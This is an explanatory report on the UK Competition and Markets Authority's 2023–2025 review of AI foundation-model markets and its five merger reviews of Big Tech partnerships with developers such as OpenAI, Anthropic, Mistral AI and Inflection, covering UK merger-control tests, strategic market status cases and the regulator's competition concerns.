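# The UK competition regulator's reviews of AI foundation models and of Big Tech's AI partnerships

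## The regulator, its first report and the merger rules

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces competition and consumer law in the UK and reviews mergers. Between 2023 and 2025 it studied the market for foundation models, the large AI models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, and examined five deals between big technology firms and developers of these models. It cleared one deal on competition grounds and found that the other four were outside its merger powers.

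The CMA is a government department, but no minister heads it. It has a legal duty to promote competition for the benefit of consumers. It can fine companies for cartels and other anti-competitive conduct, act against firms that treat consumers unfairly, investigate whole markets, and review mergers.

A foundation model is an AI model trained on very broad data that its developers or others can then adapt to many tasks. The CMA's *AI Foundation Models* (2023), the paper that launched its review, outlines the training. Developers break text or images into small pieces called tokens, and the model learns how likely each token is to appear with the others. This first stage, called pre-training, is the expensive one. The short version of the report that followed, the CMA's *AI Foundation Models* (2023), gives estimates of the computing cost of about $4 million for Meta's LLaMA and about $100 million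 for the much larger Megatron-Turing NLG. Adapting a pre-trained model, called fine-tuning, can cost very little. An academic group built Alpaca for $600 on top of a leaked copy of LLaMA. So a firm that cannot pay for pre-training can still enter the market, but only if somebody else lets it use a pre-trained model.

The CMA took an interest in foundation models partly because the government had asked regulators, in a white paper of March 2023, to work out how they could support innovation in AI in line with five principles, including safety, fairness and accountability. In the launch paper, the CMA's chief executive, Sarah Cardell, and its chair, Marcus Bokkerink, recalled that the internet and the smartphone had brought a rush of new companies. They argued that such periods can end in concentrated market power if nobody secures open competition early, and they wanted to look at foundation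 models before that happened. They left artificial general intelligence, AI alignment, jobs, copyright, data protection and the details of chip supply to others.

The work ran for 22 months:

- 4 May 2023: the CMA launched its review of foundation models.
- 18 September 2023: it published its initial report, with seven proposed principles.
- 8 December 2023: it opened its investigation of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT.
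- 11 April 2024: the CMA warned of three linked risks to competition.
- 4 September 2024: it cleared Microsoft's hiring of staff from the AI developer Inflection.
- January 2025: new merger thresholds took effect.
- 5 March 2025: it found that the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership did not qualify for merger review.

Its decisions on the other three deals, Microsoft's with Mistral AI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic, came during 2024.

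### The initial report of September 2023

For its full report, *AI Foundation Models* (2023), the CMA read the published research and consulted more than 70 organisations and people: model developers, businesses that use the models, consumer and industry bodies, and academics. Much of the evidence therefore came from parties with a stake in the outcome, and the CMA treated it with some care. It called its scenarios "stylised" and did not claim that any of them would come about. It saw signs of vibrant competition among model developers, and warned that heavy regulation could itself become a barrier to new entrants. The report described how the market might develop and did not find that anyone had yet done harm.

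In the good outcome, several independent developers compete to produce the leading models, newcomers can get the inputs they need, and both open and closed models are available. In the bad one, a handful of firms control those inputs, keep their models closed, charge unfair prices and have less reason to innovate. The CMA drew the same contrast for the markets that use foundation models, such as search and office software, where customers might switch freely between services or be locked into one company's family of products. Consumers might get accurate, reliable output, or they might face widespread false information, fake reviews and fraud.

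How the market would develop depended on questions that the CMA could not answer in 2023. Six were about how firms develop models, including what data they would use and how large the models would need to be. Developers had trained popular models on text and images from the public web, but that supply might soon run out, which would give an advantage to firms with private data, such as data from a social network. Synthetic data, which one model generates to train another, might fill the gap or might ruin the models that learn from it. Bigger models tended to perform better, and if that continued, only firms with vast computing resources could keep up. If the gains levelled off, or engineers found ways to shrink models without losing quality, new firms could enter the market more easily.

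The CMA also asked whether a few general models would come to serve most users, leaving less room for specialised rivals, and whether most customers needed the best model. A business that wants to sort its customer reviews probably doesn't need it. Early entrants might hold their lead through brand recognition, scale and feedback from users, or latecomers might learn from their mistakes and catch up cheaply. Open-source models, whose trained parameters others can download and build on, helped latecomers, but their future was in doubt, as one prominent contributor told the CMA that it intended to stop developing foundation models.

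It was also uncertain whether companies that supply a model and compete with the customers who buy it would cut those customers off or sell them a worse version, which competition lawyers call foreclosure. The CMA reasoned that foreclosure would be profitable if a company could earn more by monopolising its customers' market than by licensing the model to them. Firms were still working out how to charge for AI services, so it was unclear which would earn more. Partnerships raised the same concern, though the CMA accepted that they could also let a small developer compete by providing money or computing capacity it would otherwise lack.

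From all this the CMA drew seven principles, which it set out in a press release, the CMA's *Proposed principles to guide competitive AI markets and protect consumers*:

- Accountability: developers, and the businesses that deploy their models, answer for what the models produce for consumers.
- Access: developers can go on getting the inputs they need, such as data and compute (the computing capacity to train and run models), without unnecessary restrictions.
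- Diversity: a range of business models survives, with both open and closed models among them.
- Choice: businesses have enough options to decide how they use foundation models, whether they build one, adapt one or buy access.
- Flexibility: customers can switch between models or use several at once.
- Fair dealing: firms do not favour their own products unfairly, or use tying and bundling to force one product on the buyers of another.
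- Transparency: consumers and businesses learn enough about the risks and limits of AI-generated content to make informed choices.

In *CMA proposes new competition and consumer principles for AI foundation models*, the law firm Burness Paull matched these principles to the parts of the report. Access and diversity concern the development of models; choice, flexibility and fair dealing concern their use in other markets; transparency concerns consumers; and accountability applies throughout. The principles had no legal force of their own, and the CMA did not regard them as finished. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, reported that the CMA reduced them to six in April 2024 by incorporating flexibility into choice and fair dealing.

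The CMA listed mergers first among the things that could defeat its principles. It urged companies planning deals in this field to contact it if those deals might meet its legal thresholds.

### When a deal counts as a merger

The CMA can review a deal only if it is a "relevant merger situation" under the Enterprise Act 2002. The name suggests one company buying another, but the category is wider. The CMA's *Mergers* (2021), a guide for companies and their advisers, has three conditions, and a deal must meet all of them:

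1. Two or more enterprises cease to be distinct, or will do so if the deal goes ahead.
2. The deal passes a size test, based either on the target's UK turnover or on the share of some good or service that the parties supply.
3. The deal has not yet happened, or it happened no more than four months before the CMA refers it for an in-depth investigation. If the parties completed it without publicity and without telling the CMA, the four months start when the deal becomes public or the CMA learns of it, whichever comes first. The law allows extensions in some circumstances.

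An enterprise is all or part of the activities of a business. It need not be a company, make a profit or own any physical assets. A group of employees can be enough if their know-how lets a business activity continue. The CMA's *Mergers* (2025), the newer edition of its guide, cites the Inflection case, in which the regulator considered that the core team, with its know-how and the licences that came with it, would amount to an enterprise. A technology firm therefore cannot avoid review simply by hiring a start-up's staff without buying the company.

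Enterprises cease to be distinct when they come under common ownership or control. The lowest level of control is material influence, the ability to materially influence a company's commercial policy. A holding of more than 25% of the votes will usually confer it, because in a UK company it generally lets the holder block special resolutions, which certain major decisions require. Smaller stakes, even some below 15%, can also confer it if the investor has other means of influence, such as seats on the board. A supply agreement can count too, but the CMA does not treat dependence on a supplier as enough unless it gives the supplier a way to influence strategic commercial decisions. This limit matters for AI developers and their cloud providers. The CMA has to show only that the ability to influence exists, not that anyone has used it.

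The next level is de facto control, which Chambers' *Merger Control 2026*, a guide for lawyers, defines as the ability to determine a company's commercial policy unilaterally without holding a majority of the votes. The highest level is legal control, which generally means holding more than 50% of the votes.

A move from one level of control to a higher one can itself count as a merger. An investor that already has material influence can therefore face a review years later if it gains the power to decide what it could previously only influence. The CMA considered whether this had happened with Microsoft and OpenAI. Its decision summary, *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc*, dates Microsoft's material influence to 2019. The ordinary four-month limit for reviewing that first step had long passed by December 2023, so the CMA could review the partnership only if Microsoft had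 since gained de facto control. The CMA conceded that no "bright line" separates material influence from de facto control, so much depends on its judgement of how a relationship works in practice.

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 changed the size tests in January 2025. The CMA reviewed most of the AI deals under the older figures.

| Test | Before January 2025 | Since January 2025 |
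|---|---|---|
| Turnover | The target's UK turnover exceeds £70 million | The target's UK turnover exceeds £100 million |
| Share of supply | The parties together supply or buy at least 25% of some good or service in the UK, and the deal adds to that share | The same, and at least one party has UK turnover above £10 million |
| Hybrid | None | One party has a share of at least 33% and UK turnover above £350 million, and another has a link to the UK |

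Young AI developers often have few UK sales, so under the older rules the share of supply test could decide whether the CMA could review a deal. That test is open to argument because the share may be of goods or services "of any description", but the two businesses must overlap in something. The hybrid test requires neither an overlap nor large sales by the target, so it can now cover a dominant firm's purchase of a small developer in a field where the firm has no product. According to the law firm Ashurst, the government said in October 2025 that it would consult on making the tests more certain.

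The 2024 Act also created strategic market status, a designation the CMA can give a firm with a powerful position in a digital activity. The CMA can then set rules for the firm's conduct in that activity, and the firm must report certain mergers.

### From phase 1 to a decision

A merger review has up to two phases. In phase 1, the CMA assesses whether there is a realistic prospect that the deal is a relevant merger situation and will substantially lessen competition in the UK. If so, it must normally refer the deal to phase 2, although it may instead accept binding commitments from the companies if these remove the problem. It may also decline to refer the deal if the market is too small to matter or if benefits to customers outweigh the harm.

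Phase 2 is slower, and decisions pass to an inquiry group of independent experts, drawn from a panel that the Secretary of State appoints. The group considers both questions afresh and applies a higher threshold, which the CMA describes as a more than 50% chance that the merger will substantially lessen competition. If the merger meets that threshold, the group decides on a remedy, which can go as far as prohibiting the deal. All five AI reviews ended in phase 1.

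The CMA can end a phase 1 review without a referral for two reasons. It may clear the deal, having established that it has the power to review it and found no realistic prospect of substantial harm to competition. Or it may find that the deal does not qualify for review because it fails the tests for control or size, in which case the CMA does not have to reach a view on competition. When it closed the Microsoft–OpenAI case, the CMA said expressly that its decision was not a finding that the partnership raised no competition concerns. The CMA can still use its powers over anti-competitive agreements and whole markets against a partnership it cannot review as a merger, because those powers do not depend on the merger tests.

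## The CMA's case that a few large firms could control AI markets

In its 2023 report, the CMA described a good and a bad future for foundation models without saying which was more likely. By April 2024 it was worried about the bad one, and it published a warning on 11 April in its *AI Foundation Models Update paper* (2024). On the same day, Cardell told competition lawyers in Washington that the CMA had been "curious" when it began this work and now had "real concerns" (*Opening remarks at the American Bar Association (ABA) Chair’s Showcase*). The CMA published fuller evidence five days later in its *AI Foundation Models Technical update report* (2024).

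### Ability and motive

The CMA's argument starts from the presence of the same companies in many parts of the AI business. The CMA looked at five of them (Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Apple) and at the value chain for foundation models, which runs from inputs such as compute and data, through model development, to the products people use. Cardell showed her audience where in this chain each company was active.

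| Part of the value chain | Companies active there |
|---|---|
| Compute | Amazon, Google, Microsoft |
| Data | Google, Meta, Microsoft |
| Model development | Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft |
| Partnerships with model developers | Amazon, Google, Microsoft |
| Release of models to customers | Amazon, Google, Microsoft |
| Search | Google, Microsoft |
| Social media | Meta |
| Mobile devices and their software | Apple, Google |
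| PC operating systems and office software | Apple, Google, Microsoft |

Google is present in every market in the table except social media, and Microsoft in every one except social media and mobile. The table records only whether a firm is present, not how strong it is, so Microsoft's small search engine counts the same as Google's dominant one. But a new developer has to get compute, data and skilled staff and then reach customers, and at both stages it is likely to deal with a company that also makes models.

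That gives the large companies the ability to hold back a rival. A cloud provider would ordinarily have little reason to do so, because turning away an AI developer means losing a paying customer. But the CMA argued that AI threatens businesses these companies already dominate. For example, people who put their questions to a chatbot may stop using a search engine. A company in that position might give up some cloud revenue to protect a far more valuable business, and it might also use its control over inputs and customers to take over the new market.

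The CMA added that some AI markets might tip, meaning that one or a few providers pull so far ahead that better products can no longer dislodge them. This is more likely where a service improves as it gathers more data, adapts closely to each user, or becomes more useful as more people join. Cardell said winner-take-all dynamics had already produced a small number of powerful digital platforms, and that competition authorities could "almost certainly" have responded to them faster over the previous 10 to 15 years. If tipping is hard to reverse, authorities that wait for proof of harm may act too late.

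The CMA also reported evidence of strong competition. Developers had publicly released more than 120 foundation models between September 2023 and March 2024, bringing the known total to over 330. Google and Anthropic had released models that, on their own figures, beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on a range of tests. Small models were getting better, and some could run on a laptop. The CMA did not dispute that competition was intense, but it doubted that this would last, partly because many of the best open-source models came from Meta, Google or firms with rich backers, and these companies could stop releasing them. The French developer Mistral AI had released its first models openly in 2023 and put its newest ones under paid licences a few months later.

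### Access to compute, data and staff

The CMA's most basic worry was that a company controlling a scarce input would restrict rivals' access to it. This could stop a rival from building a competitive model. It could also protect the company's business in a related market, since a start-up without a capable model cannot build a product that might replace today's search engine or word processor.

Compute was the clearest example. Only a handful of firms could rely on their own, and the rest rented it from cloud providers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The specialised chips were in short supply, and developers told the CMA that the cost of getting them might be limiting their research. Skilled staff were scarce too. The CMA cited press reports that OpenAI had offered Google's researchers pay packages worth up to $10 million a year, and that Google had responded with special grants of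 stock. One developer said that the best engineers choose employers partly for their computing resources, so firms short of compute can also struggle to hire.

Cardell accepted that companies are free to hire, and that some concentration of inputs might be inevitable. She objected to a market in which challengers could no longer hire or keep anyone able to build a model. A few weeks after Microsoft recruited Inflection's chief executive and other staff, she also wanted the CMA to watch for hiring deals that have much the same effect as buying the whole company.

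The case was weaker on data, because the CMA found no single source that developers regarded as a must-have, though it feared that large companies could outbid others for exclusive licences. It also gave no example of a cloud provider cutting off a developer for being a rival. Three large cloud providers competed to sell compute and were designing their own chips, while Intel and AMD were bringing out chips to compete with Nvidia's. The CMA did not estimate what a provider would lose by refusing a customer or gain by weakening a rival, so its claim that providers had a motive to refuse rivals remained a plausible inference.

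Since then the CMA has acted mainly on the cloud market as a whole. An independent panel completed its investigation of cloud services in July 2025. According to the CMA's later summary, Amazon and Microsoft had significant market power, and customers struggled to switch or combine providers because of technical barriers and egress fees (charges for moving data out of a provider's cloud). Microsoft's licensing terms for running its software on cloud services also reduced competition. The panel recommended that the CMA consider giving both companies strategic market status in cloud services.

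In March 2026 Amazon and Microsoft announced steps to lower egress fees for UK customers and make their services work better with others, and the CMA chose to monitor these steps instead of opening cloud cases. By October it had concluded that the two companies could do more, according to the CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026). On 19 November it began collecting evidence from cloud developers about the systems that control who can log in to what, and about Kubernetes, a tool for running software across many machines. All this should make it easier for an AI developer to change provider, but it does not oblige a cloud company to supply scarce chips to a competitor, which was the worry in 2024.

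### Search, phones and office software

A developer with a good model still has to reach users, and most people and businesses already have a phone, a search engine and office software. The CMA feared that the companies controlling these products would steer customers towards their own AI services or those of their partners. They could pre-install a service, bundle it with something the customer needs, or make a rival's service work less well with their software.

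Microsoft was the main example. It had added Copilot to its office programs, Windows and the Bing search engine. Copilot is an assistant that runs on OpenAI's models and Microsoft's own. Google was adding AI-generated answers to its search results. The CMA accepted that such integration can be useful and efficient. For example, a business may well want an assistant that can already read its documents.

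Exclusive access to a leading model could make the problem worse. A company might use the model to strengthen its product, collect more data from the extra users, and then use that data to improve the next model. But in 2024 it was unclear whether this feedback loop worked. One developer told the CMA that it could not yet retrain its models on what users told them, and that doing so would be very expensive. There was also little evidence of lock-in. Most of the businesses and others the CMA asked had never changed model provider, and one of them thought the cost of switching was no worse than for other software.

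Parliament was still considering the bill to create strategic market status when the CMA issued its warning. The CMA gained the power to designate firms in January 2025 and has used it most where AI reaches customers. The Next Web's *The CMA opens its fourth Strategic Market Status case into Microsoft* lists three designations from October 2025: Google in search, and Apple and Google for their mobile platforms.

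The search designation covers AI Overviews, the generated summaries that Google places above its results, and AI Mode, its conversational form of search. It leaves out Google's Gemini assistant, though the CMA said it would keep that exclusion under review. In January 2026 the CMA consulted on a rule that would let publishers keep their material out of AI Overviews while still appearing in ordinary search results. In the mobile cases, it judged that AI was unlikely to end Apple's or Google's market power within five years, the minimum period it has to consider.

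The case that most closely matches the CMA's 2024 warning opened on 14 May 2026. Its launch document, *Strategic Market Status Investigation into Microsoft’s business software ecosystem* (2026), covers Microsoft's office programs, Windows, server and database software, and security products. The CMA estimated that more than 20 million people in the UK rely on them for work. The CMA included the office programs' Copilot features from the start but left open how many of Microsoft's other AI products to add.

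To designate Microsoft, the CMA must find that it has "substantial and entrenched market power" and a position of strategic significance. The activity must also have a link to the UK, and the company's turnover must exceed a set threshold. The CMA does not need evidence of past harm to impose a conduct rule afterwards. It is examining several ways in which Microsoft might favour Copilot:

- adding new AI tools to bundles that customers already buy, so that a rival has to compete with something that seems free;
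- giving its own products better technical access to Windows and Office than other developers get;
- switching features on by default or displaying them more prominently, which matters more if they learn from use and become harder to give up.

On 16 October 2026 the CMA proposed to designate Microsoft. Ingham (2026) reported in *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal* that the CMA cited barriers to switching. The CMA's plans for possible further work include AI features and cloud licensing, according to EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026). The CMA published the responses to its proposal on 2 December, and its *Proposed decision* (2026) gives 13 February 2027 as the deadline for a final decision. If the CMA designates Microsoft, it would still need a separate legal process to impose rules, and it may accept voluntary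 commitments instead, as it has with Apple's and Google's mobile platforms.

### The "interconnected web" of partnerships

The CMA's remaining concern was that large companies could get the same control through partnerships, without buying other companies. It described an "interconnected web" of over 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips. A cloud company that invests in a promising developer might gain a say in what the developer builds and where it sells, and might turn a future competitor into an ally. The CMA worried that firms could "quash competitive threats" in this way before anyone knew whether the threats were serious.

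The CMA's figure of 90 covers links formed since 2019 between the six firms and companies that develop foundation models, use them in products, or supply data or tools for them. The CMA relied on public sources and included cash investments and any relationship that either side called a partnership or collaboration. Most of the links did not involve a stake of 50% or more. The CMA left out Apple's AI investments because it could not confirm that they concerned foundation models, and it did not claim that its list was complete.

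The links were of very different kinds:

- Compute: Microsoft supplied OpenAI, and both Amazon and Google supplied Anthropic.
- Data: Google had an agreement with the online forum Reddit.
- Distribution: Amazon offered models from the Canadian developer Cohere to its cloud customers.
- Investment: Microsoft and Nvidia both put money into Inflection.

Each deal counts equally toward the total, so Microsoft's $16 million investment in Mistral AI adds as much as its $10 billion investment in OpenAI. The total also doesn't show whether a developer promised exclusivity, whether its partner can influence its decisions, or whether the developer would have survived without a partner. The CMA gave no comparable figure for another young industry, so a reader cannot tell whether 90 is unusually high.

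The overlaps between partnerships are also hard to interpret. The CMA often found that several of the six firms backed the same developer. A developer with two cloud suppliers depends less on either, which is good for competition. But the two suppliers share an interest in that developer's success and may have less reason to support its rivals.

The CMA conceded a good deal to the defenders of these deals. It accepted that partnerships are a normal part of how technology companies grow, that they can bring models to market faster, and that they may be "an essential ingredient" in the success of independent developers. It undertook to judge each on its facts, and said it would worry more if some of these features were present:

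- either party already has power over an input that developers need;
- the models involved are highly capable and have significant potential;
- either party already has power in a market where customers use, or could use, the models;
- either party gains influence over how the other develops or sells its models, especially if they exchange information and their interests could align.

Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI combined a major cloud provider, a leading model and widely used office software, so the risk to competition depended heavily on how far Microsoft could influence OpenAI. But a deal can raise all of these competition concerns without meeting the legal definition of a merger. The CMA acknowledged this, and suspected that some companies had structured their deals to stay outside the rules. Cardell also justified opening merger reviews on the grounds that some of the arrangements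 were so complex and opaque that the CMA might not be able to assess them without its merger powers.

### Six principles, and a warning about safety rules

The CMA offered its principles as the remedy for all three risks and urged companies to follow them. It had reduced them to six by merging flexibility into choice and keeping the other five. Both, it said, aimed to let customers decide how to use foundation models and change their minds later. Companies and others who commented strongly supported having principles. Nobody could be fined for ignoring them, which may help explain the support.

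Cardell also took a question about AI safety, which is outside the CMA's remit. She welcomed the new safety standards but noted that the largest technology companies were heavily involved in writing them, and said the standards must not block "innovators and challengers". A rule that costs every developer the same amount could put a start-up out of business but would be a small expense for Google. The CMA therefore backed a House of Lords committee that wanted the government to make market competition an explicit aim of its AI policy.

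She also suggested that having many models, with suitable safeguards, could limit the damage when one goes wrong. This is reasonable where the danger is that everyone depends on the same faulty system, but less convincing for deliberate misuse. One developer told the CMA that safeguards are easier to strip from an open-source model, and that nobody can monitor the model once it runs on users' own machines. Another respondent said that openness lets outsiders find faults. The CMA concluded that both open and closed models carry risks and need protections, and that these protections should not fall disproportionately on open-source developers.

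### Agreement from the US and the EU

On 23 July 2024 the CMA issued a joint statement on competition in AI with the European Commission, the US Department of Justice and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). It described much the same dangers as the CMA had: concentrated control of inputs, large firms extending their power into AI markets, and partnerships that could make both problems worse. The four authorities endorsed fair dealing, choice and interoperability (the ability of different companies' products to work together). The statement did not commit them to joint action, and each would still make its own decisions under its own laws. It showed that the other three authorities shared the CMA's concerns, but it added no new evidence for them.

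In January 2025, the FTC's staff published a report called *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*. They had used compulsory orders to obtain information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, so they could examine terms that a count of press releases would miss. They found that the cloud companies had received varying rights to consultation, some control or exclusivity, and in some cases rights to a share of revenue or profits. The developers had agreed to spend much of the money they received on their partners' cloud services. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for developers to switch provider, reduce other firms' access to compute and engineers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information that their rivals lack. They did not conclude that any of the three partnerships had broken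 the law.

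## What the five merger reviews found

The CMA decided the five cases between May 2024 and March 2025. It found too little control in three of them. In another, the businesses were too small in the UK. In the remaining case, the CMA went on to assess competition and cleared the deal.

| Deal | Decision | Main terms | Test that decided it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Mistral AI | 17 May 2024 | €15 million in convertible bonds; non-exclusive compute and distribution | Control: no material influence | Outside merger powers |
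| Microsoft–Inflection | 4 September 2024 | Hiring of almost all staff; non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology | Competition: no realistic prospect of substantial harm | Cleared |
| Amazon–Anthropic | 27 September 2024 | $4 billion in convertible notes; non-exclusive compute and distribution | Size: neither test met | Outside merger powers |
| Google–Anthropic | 19 November 2024 | Non-voting shares and convertible notes; non-exclusive compute and distribution | Control: no material influence | Outside merger powers |
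| Microsoft–OpenAI | 5 March 2025 | Over $13 billion invested; partly exclusive compute; exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's technology | Control: no move from material influence to de facto control | Outside merger powers |

### Mistral AI: a small stake

Microsoft announced its partnership with Mistral AI in February 2024, when the French developer was less than a year old. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with Mistral AI* (2024), Microsoft bought €15 million of bonds that would convert into shares at a future funding round. Other investors, including Nvidia, bought most of the €120 million bond issue. At Mistral's valuation of about $2 billion, Microsoft's bonds would convert into less than 1% of the company. Microsoft had no board seat and no veto.

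The CMA looked more closely at the commercial terms, under which Mistral had agreed to use Microsoft's cloud and to offer its main commercial models there. It asked whether these terms made Mistral dependent enough to give Microsoft material influence. Signs of such dependence would include exclusivity or limits on how the developer sells its technology. But Microsoft supplied only a modest share of the compute Mistral had under contract, and Mistral also offered its models through Amazon and on its own platform. Joint research was only a possibility. The CMA applied the same test of dependence in the later cases, which involved far larger investments.

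### Anthropic: one developer, two different tests

Amazon invested $1.25 billion in Anthropic in September 2023 and another $2.75 billion in March 2024, through notes that could convert into non-voting shares. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) reports that, alongside these investments, Amazon became Anthropic's main cloud provider, and Anthropic agreed to train models on Amazon's own chips and offer those models to Amazon's cloud customers. Amazon could also use the models in its own services and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues. The CMA considered that rights and agreements like these could contribute to material influence, which Amazon consistently denied having.

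The CMA never settled the point because the deal met neither size test. Anthropic's UK turnover in the last financial year did not exceed £70 million. For the share of supply test, the CMA asked other firms for data and tried various ways of describing and measuring what both companies supplied. It found no basis on which they reached 25%.

Google's partnership with Anthropic instead failed the merger test because the CMA found that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. Anthropic's turnover was still too low, but the CMA considered whether the two companies might together meet the share of supply test, because Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude were two of the leading models in the world. It left that question open after its finding on influence.

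Google held non-voting shares in Anthropic and notes that could convert into more of them, but it had no seat on the board. As far as Anthropic knew, nobody from Google had served on its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors. But Google had other rights under a side letter, which the two companies first signed in October 2022 and last revised in August 2024. These included a right to consult with Anthropic's management and advise it on significant business issues, which a list of shareholdings would not show. The CMA learned of these rights on 18 April 2024, during its Amazon inquiry, according to its *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024). It did not accuse either company of hiding the letter.

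The CMA accepted that consultation rights can give an investor influence, but thought Google's were unlikely to be enough, because other investors had the same or similar rights and might want Anthropic to do different things. Amazon and others also had expertise to match Google's. Anthropic bought compute from both Google and Amazon, sold its models through several channels and kept raising money from a range of investors. Internal documents showed a lot of contact between Google and Anthropic, but most of it was technical, and the CMA found no sign that Anthropic deferred to Google when setting its commercial policy.

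The argument that investors balance one another is strongest when they disagree. Amazon and Google may well agree on some questions. For example, both might prefer Anthropic to keep renting computing capacity instead of building its own data centres. The evidence that Anthropic did not defer to Google is therefore more persuasive than the number of other investors.

### Inflection: hiring a team as a merger

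On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired several people from Inflection, a two-year-old developer whose chatbot, Pi, was meant to be an emotionally intelligent companion. It had in fact hired almost the whole staff, including two of the three founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. Microsoft also paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology, and for Inflection and its shareholders to waive any claims over the hiring.

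The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) reports Microsoft's argument that it had bought no business. Microsoft said that individuals had chosen to resign and accept job offers, and that no offer depended on anyone else accepting. It said the licence merely protected these people from being sued for using what they knew, and that Inflection still owned Pi and its technology and could license them to anyone.

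To decide whether Microsoft had acquired a business, the CMA applied a distinction that the UK Supreme Court drew in 2015 between a business and "bare assets". A company that recruits engineers one at a time and buys equipment on the open market has acquired assets. It has acquired a business if the assets are worth more because they already worked together, and if some of the old activity continues. The CMA found that both conditions were met because Microsoft got a team with established projects, shared know-how and its own ways of working, which could immediately continue its work on consumer AI inside Microsoft. AI technology dates quickly, so the CMA regarded the people who develop it as the core of such a business. The companies had also arranged the move together, and the waiver had to be in place before Microsoft made its offers.

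The CMA said that the team and its know-how would have been enough even without the licence. It did not need to decide this, since Microsoft had both the team and the licence, but it means that other companies may not be able to keep a mass hiring outside the merger rules by leaving out a licence.

Inflection did not meet the turnover test, so the CMA applied the share of supply test, which has a 25% threshold. It measured share by UK visits to the websites of 14 chatbots in February 2024. ChatGPT had between 60% and 70% of visits, while Microsoft's Copilot and Inflection's Pi had no more than 5% each. The CMA counted ChatGPT's share as Microsoft's because Microsoft had been able to influence OpenAI's policy since 2019. That took the combined share well above the threshold, and Pi's small share provided the increase that the test also requires.

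Microsoft objected that the figures left out mobile apps and chatbots built into other software, and that it had put the list together in a hurry to help the CMA. The CMA agreed that the figures had limits but thought the data good enough. ChatGPT's lead was so large that more complete figures would probably not have brought the total below 25%, and whether to count ChatGPT at all mattered much more than the gaps in the data.

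The CMA established that it could review the deal, then asked whether Microsoft had removed a significant rival. It looked at two markets, consumer chatbots and foundation models, and found no realistic prospect of substantial harm in either. Pi was the tenth most visited of the 14 chatbots and far behind the ninth. Its share was not growing, though many rivals were gaining users. Its underlying model performed about as well on standard tests as many competitors' models, but most rival developers knew little about Inflection or saw it as one firm among many. Microsoft's internal documents rarely mentioned it. Inflection had also begun to offer its model to businesses, but the potential customers the CMA asked saw nothing in it they could not get elsewhere.

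The CMA concluded that Inflection would have struggled to win customers, and that rivals could easily copy Pi's emotional intelligence if users came to value it. Inflection might have become a stronger competitor, and the CMA did not have to prove that Inflection's next products would succeed in order to find harm. Some of the evidence came from people with an interest in the deal, including Suleyman, who by then ran Microsoft's consumer AI business. The visitor figures and rivals' views did not depend on those people and supported the same conclusion.

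### OpenAI: a high degree of influence

Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI was much closer than the others. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, more in 2021, $10 billion in January 2023 and a further substantial sum in October 2024. It had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology, except for some parts, such as anything amounting to artificial general intelligence. OpenAI could still use and sell the technology, and the two companies shared revenue from it. For most of the partnership, OpenAI had to get all its compute from Microsoft.

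The CMA could have examined Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI in 2019. The staff who watch for mergers saw no need, because the AI sector was at a much earlier stage and OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK. In February 2023 Microsoft sent them a briefing note about its new agreements. They again decided not to investigate, because they thought Microsoft had probably been able to influence OpenAI since 2019 and the new agreements had not changed that. By the time the CMA opened its inquiry, the time limit for reviewing that influence had long passed, so it could only review whether Microsoft had since gained de facto control.

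Microsoft acknowledged during the inquiry that it had been able to influence OpenAI since 2019. This did little harm to its case, because the CMA still had to prove the higher level of control.

#### Altman's dismissal and return

The events that prompted the inquiry took less than a week. On 17 November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controls OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Two days later Microsoft announced it had hired him to run a new research lab. On 20 November a large majority of OpenAI's staff threatened to join him at Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. The next day Microsoft confirmed it would hire any of them who wanted to move. That evening OpenAI announced that Altman would return and that most of the board would be replaced.

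The CMA concluded from internal documents that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events", although from the outside it had appeared to overturn the decision of a board on which it had no seat. Microsoft had less than an hour's notice of the announcement and barely spoke to the board afterwards. OpenAI's staff and executives organised the petition. Microsoft gave its views on the new board members, but only through Altman, and its role in choosing them was not decisive.

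The CMA also accepted that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support. Microsoft had promised the staff jobs, which made their threat to leave more credible. But that support worked only because most of the staff were prepared to leave, so the episode does not show that Microsoft could have forced his return by itself.

#### Money, compute and technology

The CMA then looked at how the partnership worked day to day. As an investor, Microsoft had few formal rights beyond the usual financial protections, but its staff were in regular contact with OpenAI's senior managers. The CMA also saw instances of Microsoft using its position as the largest funder to exert considerable influence over OpenAI's commercial policy.

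Microsoft's influence over OpenAI had limits. Microsoft gained the right to send a non-voting observer to OpenAI's board in December 2023 and gave it up in July 2024. The board grew from four members to ten, most of them independent. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors including Thrive Capital, SoftBank, Nvidia and Microsoft, and arranged credit from a group of banks, which made it less dependent on Microsoft's money.

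Supplying compute gave Microsoft more influence over OpenAI, because OpenAI's needs were growing quickly and it had no other supplier. The CMA found that Microsoft could use that dependence to put significant pressure on OpenAI. The arrangement had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with some companies that used other cloud providers.

The evidence on technology came from particular deals. In early 2023 OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the company seems to have built its product using OpenAI's ordinary paid service instead. When Apple wanted ChatGPT features on its devices, Microsoft seems to have been content for OpenAI to make the deal. OpenAI also launched a version of ChatGPT for businesses that competed for Microsoft's customers, which would be hard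 to explain if Microsoft decided what OpenAI sold.

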